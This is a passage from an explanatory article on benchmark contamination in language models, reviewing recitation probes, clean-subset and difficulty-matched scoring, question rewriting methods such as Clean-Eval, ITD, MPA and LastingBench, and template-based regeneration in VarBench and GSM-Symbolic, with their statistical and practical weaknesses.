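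Meta could not produce a usable estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MBPP, which were among the most cited benchmarks. Eight-token overlaps with the training data were so common that even strict cut-offs flagged too many items.

### Zero credit for recited items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study of 20 benchmarks, let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. It flagged only items that a model could write out in full, which avoids the problem of innocent overlaps.

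Each prompt contained solved examples, usually three to five, and a test question. The researchers switched off every stopping rule except a length limit, then compared the text the model wrote after its answer with the test set, excluding the question and examples in the prompt.

An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, all the answer options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer in a single generated item. Differences in capitalization, spacing and the order of the options are ignored, but paraphrases and equivalent formulas don't count as matches. For HumanEval, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that passes the tests doesn't count either.

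The researchers took the scores from separate, ordinary test runs and gave zero credit for every leaked item. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
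| GPQA leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Original average, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack average | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It is also last under two looser matching rules, one of which requires only the question.

ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 because 158 of the 164 problems had leaked and no longer earn credit. ERNIE solved all six remaining problems, and six out of 164 is 3.66%. No model with the same 158 leaked problems could have scored higher, however good it was. The score is a penalty that removes credit for every item whose result nobody can trust. It would be an accurate estimate of ability only if ERNIE would have failed all 158 problems without the leak.

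The clean-subset scores, which can be worked out from the published figures, look very different.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Original | Clean subset (calculated) | Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.00 | 100 (6 of 6 items) | 3.66 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 97 (71 of 73) | 14.20 |
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 86–87 | 17.21 |
| GPQA | 59.15 | 50 (147 of 293) | 32.81 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE would still be slightly ahead of the other three models, which score between 72% and 85% on their own clean subsets. On GPQA, its 8-point lead over the next best models disappears. Neither comparison is reliable, because the remaining items may differ in difficulty and some may have leaked without ERNIE reproducing them. The uncontaminated score could lie almost anywhere between the Anti-Hack score and the original.

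The Anti-Hack score can depend heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but more tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the problems, but only 6.1% of them together with the HumanEval+ solution. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+ but 3.66 on HumanEval.

ERNIE's fall to last place also depends on the assumption that each model would have earned none of its lost points without the leak. If each would instead have earned some fixed share of them, ERNIE stays last when that share is below about 52% and returns to first place when it is above about 65%. The higher figure is plausible, since DeepSeek's and Tencent's models, which recited little, originally scored 76% and 89% on HumanEval, 96% and 95% on OpenBookQA, and 84% and 85% on GSM8K. The ranking does show that ERNIE's lead depends on items it had memorized.

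The probe cannot find paraphrased or translated copies, or items that a model has learned but doesn't write out within the length limit. A model that learned test items one at a time, scattered among other text, might be less likely to continue with the next one than a model trained on the whole file. According to the study, a leak rate of zero doesn't prove that the training data is clean. The method also needs a model that keeps writing after its answer, as base models naturally do.

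The method can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one sentence can work out the other. All four models "recited" 13–14% of WinoGrande this way. The paper doesn't treat these matches as evidence of a leak, but still deducts them from the Anti-Hack score. These deductions account for about a third of DeepSeek's average loss of 1.5 points.

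### Matching the items for difficulty

The clean subset may be harder or easier than the full test, and one remedy is to measure difficulty and adjust for it. Braun proposes using a panel of reference models that cannot have memorized the items, either because they are older than the benchmark or because someone has checked their training data. An item's difficulty is measured by the share of the panel that gets it right. The evaluator then resamples the suspicious and unsuspicious items until both groups have the same spread of difficulty, and compares the tested model's accuracy on the two groups.

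Suppose the panel shows that the 1,000 items in the example divide into easy and hard questions. The tested model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 flagged | 225 | 75 | 80% |
| 700 unflagged | 175 | 525 | 60% |

Three quarters of the flagged items are easy, but only one quarter of the unflagged ones are. If the evaluator reweights the unflagged items so that easy items carry three quarters of the weight, accuracy on them becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, and the 20-point gap disappears. Reweighting can also correct the clean-subset score. The full benchmark has 400 easy and 600 hard items, and weighting the unflagged items in that proportion gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, the correct score for the full benchmark.

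This adjustment is less reliable with real items. If the panel was trained on leaked items, those items look easy, and the adjustment removes some of the inflation it was supposed to reveal. An older panel is less likely to have been trained on them, but the items that are hard for it may not be the ones that are hard for newer models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU items once from 99 older models and once from 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, although the noise in the data would have allowed 0.97. Among models of similar overall ability, between 30% and 45% of items were also noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral, Solar or Yi models than for Llama models.

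Reweighting cannot help when nearly every item has leaked, because too few are left. For ERNIE, only six of HumanEval's 164 problems remain, and no adjustment can turn the score on those six into an estimate for the full set.

Braun recommends reporting the raw and matched figures together and listing the members of the panel. The proposal has not yet been shown to work on a known leak. It belongs to a detector that looks for traces of memorization in a model's internal activity, and that detector found no contamination even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

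A study of a different kind of filter gives some idea of how much matching can achieve. MMLU-Pro's makers took questions from MMLU, dropped those that at least five of a panel of eight models got right, and reviewed the rest. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compares how models rank on the 6,580 questions that remained and on all 13,147 questions in the same subjects. It counts how often two models swap order between the sets, using 1,191 pairs of models with no connection to the panel.

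| Questions compared with the full set | Pairs that swap order |
|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size | 6–19 |
| Subsets matched on subject and difficulty | 28–48 |
| Subsets also matched on the correct answer's letter | 46–63 |
| Questions that MMLU-Pro kept | 113 |

Matching explained much of the reshuffling, and most of the rest came from weak models. Those below 40% on the full set scored 24–27% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there was close to random. Among pairs in which both models scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only three of 241 swapped order, no more than in the matched subsets. A clean subset can therefore be so hard that it cannot rank weaker models.

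A second group of swaps involved models descended from Llama 2, which had four of the eight votes on the panel. When a filter drops the questions that certain models get right, it keeps the ones they get wrong, which lowers the scores of those models and of models related to them. The same would happen if an evaluator treated every question that a few leading models solve as probably leaked. Li cautions that the matched subsets were still slightly easier than the surviving questions, and that the later review may also have contributed.

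### Which removals change the ranking

Balepur and colleagues ranked their ten models on the 12 benchmarks before and after removing flawed items. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random and averaged the results over 100 draws.

Removing the items that were online did not change the ranking of the ten models. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 87.8% to 87.0%, and to 87.1% in the control that removed random items instead. Every model had the same items removed, so all ten were still scored on the same test. The ranking could have changed if each model had a separate list of removed items. A stable ranking also does not show that the scores were clean, because a leak that helps every model about equally does not change their order.

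Removing badly written items had a larger effect. The researchers used language models to check each question against 19 rules from education research, covering faults such as unclear wording, implausible wrong options and more than one correct answer. When they removed every item that broke two or more rules, some models moved by up to two places in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927, compared with 0.986 when items were removed at random, and a permutation test confirmed that the difference was larger than expected by chance.

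The selection problem applies here as well, so the new order may not be the right one. HellaSwag dropped out entirely because every one of its sampled items broke at least two rules. Items with errors also tend to be harder. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* found that MMLU questions flagged for wrong answer keys or similar faults were much harder than the rest, as one would expect when the official answer is wrong. Moore and Diana (2026) point out in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* that a filtered subset may differ from the full test in content and difficulty, and that a random control of the same size only rules out sampling noise. They would find it more convincing to repair the faulty items, keep the test's coverage intact, and run every model again on both versions.

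## Rewriting questions without changing their meaning

Rewriting avoids the selection problem because every item stays in the test, so the cleaned benchmark should cover the same topics at the same difficulty. But producing hundreds or thousands of rewordings is hard. Evaluators usually have another language model write them, and some of its rewordings change the question's meaning.

### What each edit disturbs

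Take an invented multiple-choice item:

*Which gas do plants take in from the air for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen. B. Nitrogen. C. Carbon dioxide. D. Hydrogen.*

The answer is C. A model trained on this item may have memorized the question's exact wording, the letter C, the words "carbon dioxide", or some combination of these, and different edits change different ones.

| Edit | Possible result | Memory cue it disturbs |
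|---|---|---|
| New syntax | For photosynthesis, which gas do plants take in from the air? | Word order |
| Synonyms | Which gas do plants absorb from the atmosphere for photosynthesis? | Individual words |
| Back-translation (into Chinese and back) | What gas do plants absorb from the air when they photosynthesize? | Word order and individual words |
| Added context | Maya keeps ferns in a sunny window. Which gas do plants take in … | The opening of the item |
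| Reworded options | C. CO₂ | The text of the right answer |
| Reordered options | A. Carbon dioxide … C. Oxygen | The letter of the right answer |
| Extra wrong option | E. Helium | The familiar set of options |
| Translation | Quel gaz les plantes absorbent-elles … | All the English wording, but not numbers or most names |

Each edit leaves some cues in place. Reordering the options stops a model from relying on a memorized "C", but not on a memorized "carbon dioxide". Adding context can leave the original sentence intact. Evaluators therefore combine edits. Sun and colleagues later compared twenty single and combined strategies on deliberately contaminated models.

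### Clean-Eval: paraphrase, filter, pick the least similar

*Clean-Eval* (2023) was an early attempt to automate rewriting. It works in four steps:

1. A version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 paraphrases the item in three ways.
2. The same model translates the text into other languages and back into English, which produces more candidates.
3. The model then judges whether each candidate is equivalent to the original. If the rewriting fails this check, the original item stays in the test.
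4. BLEURT scores the remaining candidates, and the one with the lowest score goes into the test. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how similar in meaning people would find two sentences.

The last two steps have opposing effects. BLEURT measures similarity of meaning, so choosing the candidate with the lowest score favors the one whose meaning has probably changed most. The equivalence check has to reject any candidate whose meaning has changed too much. On SST2, a test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the model scored 78% on the rewritten items with the check and 56%, close to guessing, without it.

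The researchers simulated a leak by putting the test item into the prompt as the solved example. For the uncontaminated score, they took the example from another part of the dataset. They call this setting "possibly" uncontaminated because they did not know what the model had been trained on. In the third setting, they used the original item as the example and asked the rewritten version as the question. They sampled about 300 items per benchmark. The table shows some of the results for text-davinci-003, in percent.

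| Benchmark | Contaminated | Uncontaminated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 80.00 | 71.00 | 71.67 |
| MMLU | 73.67 | 59.00 | 57.00 |
| GSM8K | 64.33 | 12.33 | 50.67 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 65.00 | 35.00 | 60.00 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 92.00 | 90.00 | 75.00 |

On MNLI and MMLU, rewriting brought the score close to its uncontaminated level. On GSM8K, the simulated leak added 52 points and rewriting removed fewer than 14 of them, so about three quarters of the inflation remained. The leak was simulated by putting the original problem in the prompt. Since a reworded arithmetic problem keeps the same numbers, the model could match it to the original and copy the answer.

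On COPA, by contrast, the leak had raised the score by only 2 points, but rewriting lowered it by 17, leaving it 15 points below the uncontaminated score. Removing memorization alone could not push the score below the uncontaminated one, so most likely some rewritten items were harder or no longer matched their answers. Ten of the 18 benchmarks scored by accuracy had lower scores after rewriting than without contamination, though several of these differences are small enough to be noise.

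A second experiment used a more realistic leak, fine-tuning Llama 2 on the test items for about 40 passes. Rewriting the items again left some scores above the level without the leak and others below it. On AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, the model scored 32% without the leak, 54% with it and 51% after rewriting. On RTE, which resembles MNLI, the corresponding scores were 81%, 99% and 68%.

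### ITD: rewriting only what looks leaked

Clean-Eval rewrites the benchmark once for everyone. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, proposed a method (ITD) that tailors the rewriting to the model under test:

1. **Detect.** The Min-K% detector flags items that look leaked, based on the 20 tokens that the model finds least likely.
2. **Rewrite.** GPT-4 rewrites the flagged items. For MMLU, it rewords the question and options but keeps technical terms and numbers. For GSM8K, it changes the story but is supposed to keep the numbers, the calculation and the answer. For example, a question about bolts of blue and white fiber for a robe became one about cups of flour and water for a pizza.
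3. **Re-check.** The detector examines the new version.
4. **Repeat.** If the item still looks familiar to the model, GPT-4 rewrites the rewrite, up to three times in all.

To test this on a known leak, the researchers trained Llama 2 on half of the items in each benchmark. They had split the items so that the original model was equally accurate on both halves. The score on the half left out of training is therefore a reasonable estimate of the uncontaminated score on the leaked half.

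| Accuracy of the contaminated Llama 2 model | GSM8K | MMLU (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
| Leaked items after ITD | 30.9% | 70.9% |
| Leaked items, all of them rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Items left out of training | 18.6% | 53.6% |

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues report that ITD reduced accuracy by a relative 22.9% on GSM8K (9.2 percentage points) and 19.0% on MMLU (16.6 points). When inflation is measured against accuracy on the items left out of training, ITD removed 43% of it on GSM8K and 49% on MMLU.

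Part of the shortfall comes from the detector, which flagged only 62.7% of the leaked GSM8K items and 79.4% of the leaked MMLU items. But even rewriting every leaked item removed only 53% of the score inflation on GSM8K and 77% on MMLU, so a perfect detector would not have eliminated it.

The detector also determines how much the scores of ordinary models change. It flagged 52.8% of GSM8K for Phi-3-mini, whose score fell from 79.8% to 75.6%, but only 0.1% for Mistral 7B, whose score fell from 41.7% to 41.4%. When the researchers rewrote the whole test, the scores were 73.0% and 39.7%. Nobody knows the uncontaminated score of either model, so we cannot tell from these drops how accurate the correction is. Two models also no longer answer the same questions, because the test is tailored to each one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the resulting bias is small compared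 with the inflation that rewriting removes.

The original Llama 2 base model, which had not been trained on the leaked half, was tested on both versions to see whether rewriting had changed the difficulty. Its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and fell from 45.7% to 44.0% on MMLU. This suggests that MMLU's overall difficulty changed little, but it is weak evidence about GSM8K, because a model that fails seven problems in eight would fail most of them in any wording. On both benchmarks, some items could also have become easier and others harder without much effect on the total.

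People also compared the rewritten items with the originals and found that the answer had changed during rewriting in 3.9% of the GSM8K samples, although GPT-4 had instructions to keep the numbers. The researchers report that GPT-4's new reference answers were still correct in these cases. An evaluator using the old answer key would mark correct responses to these items wrong.

### MPA: five edits at once

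Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, applied five edits together to each multiple-choice item. Their method, MPA, rewords the question, rewords the options, shuffles the options, adds context that doesn't help with the answer, and adds a fifth option, which is wrong. One copy of GPT-4-Turbo, the "probing agent", writes every change except the shuffle, which needs no model. Another copy, the "judge agent", accepts each written change or sends it back for another try. GSM8K questions have no answer options, so MPA only rewords them and adds context.

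All six models tested did worse on all four rewritten benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 84.40% to 68.86% on MMLU and from 95.22% to 88.50% on GSM8K. The researchers interpret the drops as a sign of possible contamination. However, two of the edits also make the test harder for a model that has never seen the questions. A fifth answer option lowers the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 20%, and extra context gives the model more to read and more chances to make a mistake. Rewording and the extra option lowered scores the most. Shuffling the options had less effect, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it slightly raised the scores of two GPT models.

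The researchers had thirty people check 1,800 rewritten questions. The checkers judged 94% equivalent to the originals and said the answer was still correct for 97%. Faulty rewrites therefore probably explain only part of the 15.5-point drop on MMLU. But the checkers saw the rewordings, added context and extra options in separate samples, and the final test combines all these edits, so the errors could add up.

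The other evidence comes from 30 new reasoning questions, which no model could have memorized. GPT-4 got 60% right in both the original and rewritten versions. This supports the idea that rewriting alone doesn't lower scores, but the sample is tiny. On MMLU, GPT-4-Turbo lost a net 18% of its correct answers when the questions were rewritten. The same loss on the new questions would have been about three of 18 correct answers, which chance could easily hide.

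### LastingBench: rewriting the passage

In some benchmarks, the model gets a question and a long set of documents that contain the answer. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cleans such benchmarks by changing the content of the documents.

One method uses the model DeepSeek-R1 to look for leaked items. An item counts as leaked if the model answers it correctly without the documents, gets a reworded version wrong, or still gives the original answer after the question is changed to contradict that answer. By these criteria, 61% to 81% of the items in four benchmarks needed revision. The criteria also flag items that a model can answer from general knowledge without having seen the benchmark, such as which city a famous building is in.

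For each flagged item, a reasoning model works through the question, and its reasoning serves as a search query to find the evidence in the documents. If the model can answer from the retrieved parts alone, they contain enough evidence. A language model then writes several versions in which the evidence supports a different answer, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars".

Fang and colleagues choose among the versions using perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a text is to a model. They compute PPL(q) − PPL(q | C) for the question q and each rewritten passage C, then keep the passage with the highest value, which they interpret as the one that most strongly contradicts the model's knowledge. But PPL(q) is the same for every version, so the rule picks the passage that makes the question least surprising. This seems to measure how well the passage fits the question rather than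 how strongly it contradicts the model's knowledge.

LastingBench claims to preserve the benchmark's "original evaluative intent", and the task is still to find an answer in the documents. But it changes the facts and the correct answer, which is closer to regenerating the question than rewriting it. A model that answers "Dubai" from memory now gets the question wrong, which rewording could not guarantee.

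On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 45%. As a control, Fang and colleagues replaced the answer with a random alternative instead of a carefully chosen contradiction. GPT-4o scored 49%, so most of the drop came from changing the answer, whatever the replacement. Some of the drop may have occurred because GPT-4o could no longer rely on memorized answers. But a model that had never seen the benchmark could also do worse when the documents contradict something it knows, or when the original fact remains elsewhere in them. Fang and colleagues did not compare a clean model with a contaminated copy, so their results can't separate these effects.

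### Scores that change without a leak

Fang and colleagues also tried simply rewording the questions, leaving the documents and answers unchanged. On 2WikiMQA, another benchmark of this kind, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, and they take such drops as a sign of memorization. But GPT-4o stayed at 72%, and losing a memorized cue cannot explain why Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% or why Claude 3 Haiku rose from 60% to 70%.

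Rewording a question can change a model's accuracy even if the question never leaked. This difference, called a form gap, can look just like the removal of score inflation caused by leaks. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 points when 599 school science questions from ARC were reworded. The study did not check for contamination, so the loss could come from leaked questions, faulty rewordings, or sensitivity to phrasing even on questions the models had never seen.

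In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) measured this sensitivity more directly. They asked models whether 50 theorems from Mathlib, a public library of computer-checked mathematics, were true, presenting each in its original wording and about six others. Every model answered the original wording correctly for 43 of the theorems. Among those, DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of the theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41.9%, even though they had removed paraphrases that failed their quality check. Nearly all of Haiku's errors on these rewordings persisted when they sampled its answers eight times, so randomness in the responses does not explain these errors.

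A benchmark with one rewording per item would show smaller losses, because here a single error across six versions counted as a loss. But the losses would still differ between models, and Haiku could look more contaminated than DeepSeek only because it is more sensitive to wording.

The type of edit matters too. Turning a comparison around, such as rewriting √x ≥ 0 as 0 ≤ √x, led to errors on 16.7% of such items for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for GPT-4o. Replacing a term with its definition led to errors on 10% of items for GPT-4o and 6% for Sonnet. The samples are small, but the choice of edits could affect which model scores higher.

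### Faulty rewrites and how to catch them

The simplest checks compare only the wording and length of the two versions. Navarro Carranza's program accepted a paraphrase if it differed from the original and was at least 60% as long. Reading some of the accepted paraphrases showed that the models had added or left out information. A length check can catch a truncated question, but it doesn't detect the removal of a word like "not".

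Clean-Eval and MPA instead ask a language model to judge equivalence, so the result depends on the criterion the judge is given. MPA's judge checks whether two questions are "assessing the same concept or knowledge area", which is a weaker requirement than having the same answer. Sun and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. The original question asks at what age you can vote. MPA added a scene about democratic participation that begins "In the United States". Both versions are about the voting age, but the original names no country, and its reference answer is wrong for the new version.

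The judge also has to be a capable model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro, when used as judges, accepted GSM8K rewrites whose meaning had changed. Even GPT-4-Turbo still missed some subtle changes when it judged rewrites written by the weaker models.

Mistakes in rewritten questions are easy to miss, as one of ITD's published examples shows. Its instructions to GPT-4 include a sample rewrite of a question about when the Renaissance took place. The rewrite changes the correct option, "The Late Middle Ages", to "The historic era just before the Renaissance", which cannot be right. It also changes a wrong option, "The Classical Antiquity", to "The period marking the transition from the Middle Ages", which is now the best answer.

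Another example starts with a GSM8K problem in which each of 20 chickens eats three cups of feed a day. The flock gets 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 20 for the last meal. The rewrite replaces the chickens with butterflies but drops the word "each", so the owner prepares only 3 liters of food a day for all 20 butterflies, yet they eat 15 liters in the morning. The reference answer is still 20. A faulty rewrite like this can reward the memorization it was supposed to remove, because a model that has memorized the solution may give that answer, while an uncontaminated model that reads the question carefully finds a contradiction.

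Human reviewers can catch such errors, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Two people who reviewed 30 of the FormInv paraphrases agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and had to discuss the disputed cases. Fluent writing can also make a change in content harder to notice. In a test by Firoozi and colleagues that Moore and Diana review, an automated system revised 20 economics questions. Experts found the language acceptable in 18, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

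Trying to improve a question while rewriting it can also introduce new flaws. Moore and Diana report that Balepur and colleagues asked language models to repair TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of the flaws their tool had found in each one. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model, but 56–68% of the revised questions had at least one flaw that the original lacked. These figures are rough because the same automated tool graded the revisions.

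In mathematics, a program that checks proofs mechanically, called a proof assistant, can sometimes settle whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Thomas and Thomas used one called Lean to show that certain paraphrases were false. In one original theorem, if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. In the paraphrase, a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is wrong, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Seven of the 15 paraphrases they audited in this category contained a similar mistake. But someone has to translate each statement into formal language first, and most benchmark questions have no such translation.

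Their cheaper method is a vote among several models. If all the models answer the original correctly but most of them fail the paraphrase, the paraphrase is probably faulty. Thomas and Thomas applied this to MathCheck, which includes reworded arithmetic problems, using four models and 129 pairs of an original and a paraphrase. The vote flagged four paraphrases and cost less than $10. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The table shows how many pairs each model answered correctly in both versions, calculated from the published percentages.

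| Model | All 129 pairs | Without the four flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

Neighboring models were only one pair apart, so a handful of bad items was enough to reorder them. The new ranking is not necessarily better. GPT-4o fell in the ranking because it was the only model to give the expected answer to three of the flagged paraphrases, and a voting rule always penalizes a model that is right when the others are wrong. One of the three was a wordy version of a problem about how far a throw lands beyond a target's range. The other models gave the length of the whole throw. The paraphrase may have caused this, or the models may have read it carelessly.

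The vote also missed errors. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the pairs themselves and found four more faulty paraphrases. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answer, so the vote did not flag it. This could happen more often on a leaked benchmark, where models that have memorized the answers may give the expected answer even when the paraphrase is wrong.

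## Generating new versions of a question with recomputed answers

Regenerating a question, unlike rewording it, changes the answer, so each new version needs its own reference answer. For problems with numbers, a short program can calculate it.

### How a template works

A template can produce many versions of one item. It consists of the item's text with slots in place of the numbers, a function that computes the answer, and a range of values for each slot. For the baker problem, the text is *A baker fills t trays with r rolls each and sells s of the rolls. How many rolls are left?* and the function is t × r − s. Suppose t and r can range from 2 to 100 and s from 1 to 5,000.

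| t | r | s | Computed answer | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 45 | 27 | The original item |
| 8 | 15 | 52 | 68 | About as hard |
| 3 | 10 | 45 | −15 | Infeasible: the baker sells more rolls than there are |
| 47 | 86 | 1,958 | 2,084 | Feasible, but harder arithmetic |

The function returns −15 without raising an error, so the template needs the extra condition s ≤ t × r. Problems involving division often need a condition that the result is a whole number.

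No such condition rules out the last row, which describes a possible bakery and is still solved by multiplying and then subtracting. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how models perform on harder versions of the same problem, defines the versions from one template as sharing a "reasoning graph", that is, the same steps connected in the same way. But a model that has never seen the baker problem is still more likely to make a mistake on 47 × 86 than on 6 × 12. If its score falls, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it had memorized the original problem.

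### VarBench

In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn the GSM8K test questions into templates, each with slots for the numbers and a function that computes the answer. Experts checked that the slots matched the function's inputs and that the function returned the reference answer when given the original numbers. If either check failed, the model generated the template and function again.

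A question's original numbers don't determine which other numbers make sense, so the ranges needed a separate check. One GSM8K problem begins "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber." The model proposed 1 to 100 bolts of blue fiber, but an odd number would require a fractional number of white bolts, so the range was limited to even numbers. Human checkers changed about 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the functions.

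Qian and colleagues call the result GSM+. They drew new numbers five times and averaged the scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.1% | 46.3% |
| Phi 3 Mini | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 75.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 36.3% | 17.0% |

They conclude that many of the models had probably trained on GSM8K items, but their examples show that the arithmetic had also become harder. One problem changed from buying 2 shirts at $30 each with a 40% discount to buying 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59% discount. Llama 3 used the right method on the new version but calculated 0.59 × 676 as 401.24 instead of 398.84.

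In another example, a girl gets $5 a day, spends some of it on lollipops and saves the rest for 5 days. The new version changes these numbers to $68 a day and 76 days. Llama 3 left out the pocket money and multiplied the cost of the lollipops by 76, which is a mistake in method. It may have relied on a memorized solution to the original, or the strange numbers may have caused the error.

For comparison, Qian and colleagues paraphrased the GSM8K problems without changing the numbers. This did not consistently lower scores, and they suggest that the models had learned more than the exact wording. Harder arithmetic in the versions with new numbers would produce the same pattern, and they had no uncontaminated model to tell the two explanations apart.

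For multiple-choice questions, VarBench replaces the answer options instead. Scores fell much less, for example from 61.9% to 59.6% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B on the ARC science questions. New options can also introduce errors. For the question "Which technology was developed most recently?", the published list of right answers includes the electric car and the list of wrong answers includes the powered vacuum cleaner, even though electric cars were on sale in the 1890s and came first.

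### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote the best-known templates, which cover 100 GSM8K test problems. They chose number ranges that they considered close to the original values. They reviewed ten versions of each problem by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on every set. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce if a model solved each question with the same probability p. For a set of 100 questions, this is 10 × √(p(1 − p)) points.

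| Model | 100 original problems | Average of 50 new sets | Standard deviation across sets | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models did worse on the new versions, which they saw as a possible sign of contamination. Scores also varied from set to set, even though only names and numbers had changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. They took these results as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

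In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov dispute both the statistics and the interpretation. They argue that the variation is expected because a model that sometimes makes mistakes will do better on some sets than on others. As the table shows, the scores varied less than chance would predict. This is probably because all 50 sets use the same templates, and a model solves some of these nearly every time and others almost never.

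The drops are also uncertain. With only 100 original problems, Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the new versions. When Ivanova and colleagues tested the 25 models individually, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. They also tested seven models from different families as a group and found weak evidence of a general decline.

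Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b (which did worse) and Llama3-8b (which did better), seem to be affected by a copying error. In the table published by Mirzadeh and colleagues, each model has exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the 100 original questions differ by 17 points for Gemma-7b and 13 points for Llama3-8b.

The critics also object to the ranges from which the templates draw numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues print an example template about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys and the answer is 14, but the template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of the larger numbers from how often two models make mistakes in plain addition. By their estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations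 right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was under one point. The estimate covers only one template, so it shows that number size could matter but not how much it did overall.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, conceding that most of their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem solves it every time, whatever names it contains, so an answer should not be treated as a weighted coin toss. This is an argument about what counts as reasoning. To estimate score inflation, an evaluator only needs to know how much a clean model's results would vary, and even clean models make occasional mistakes.

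In their more relevant reply, on arithmetic, they extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and a single error makes the answer wrong, the difference in accuracy would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8.

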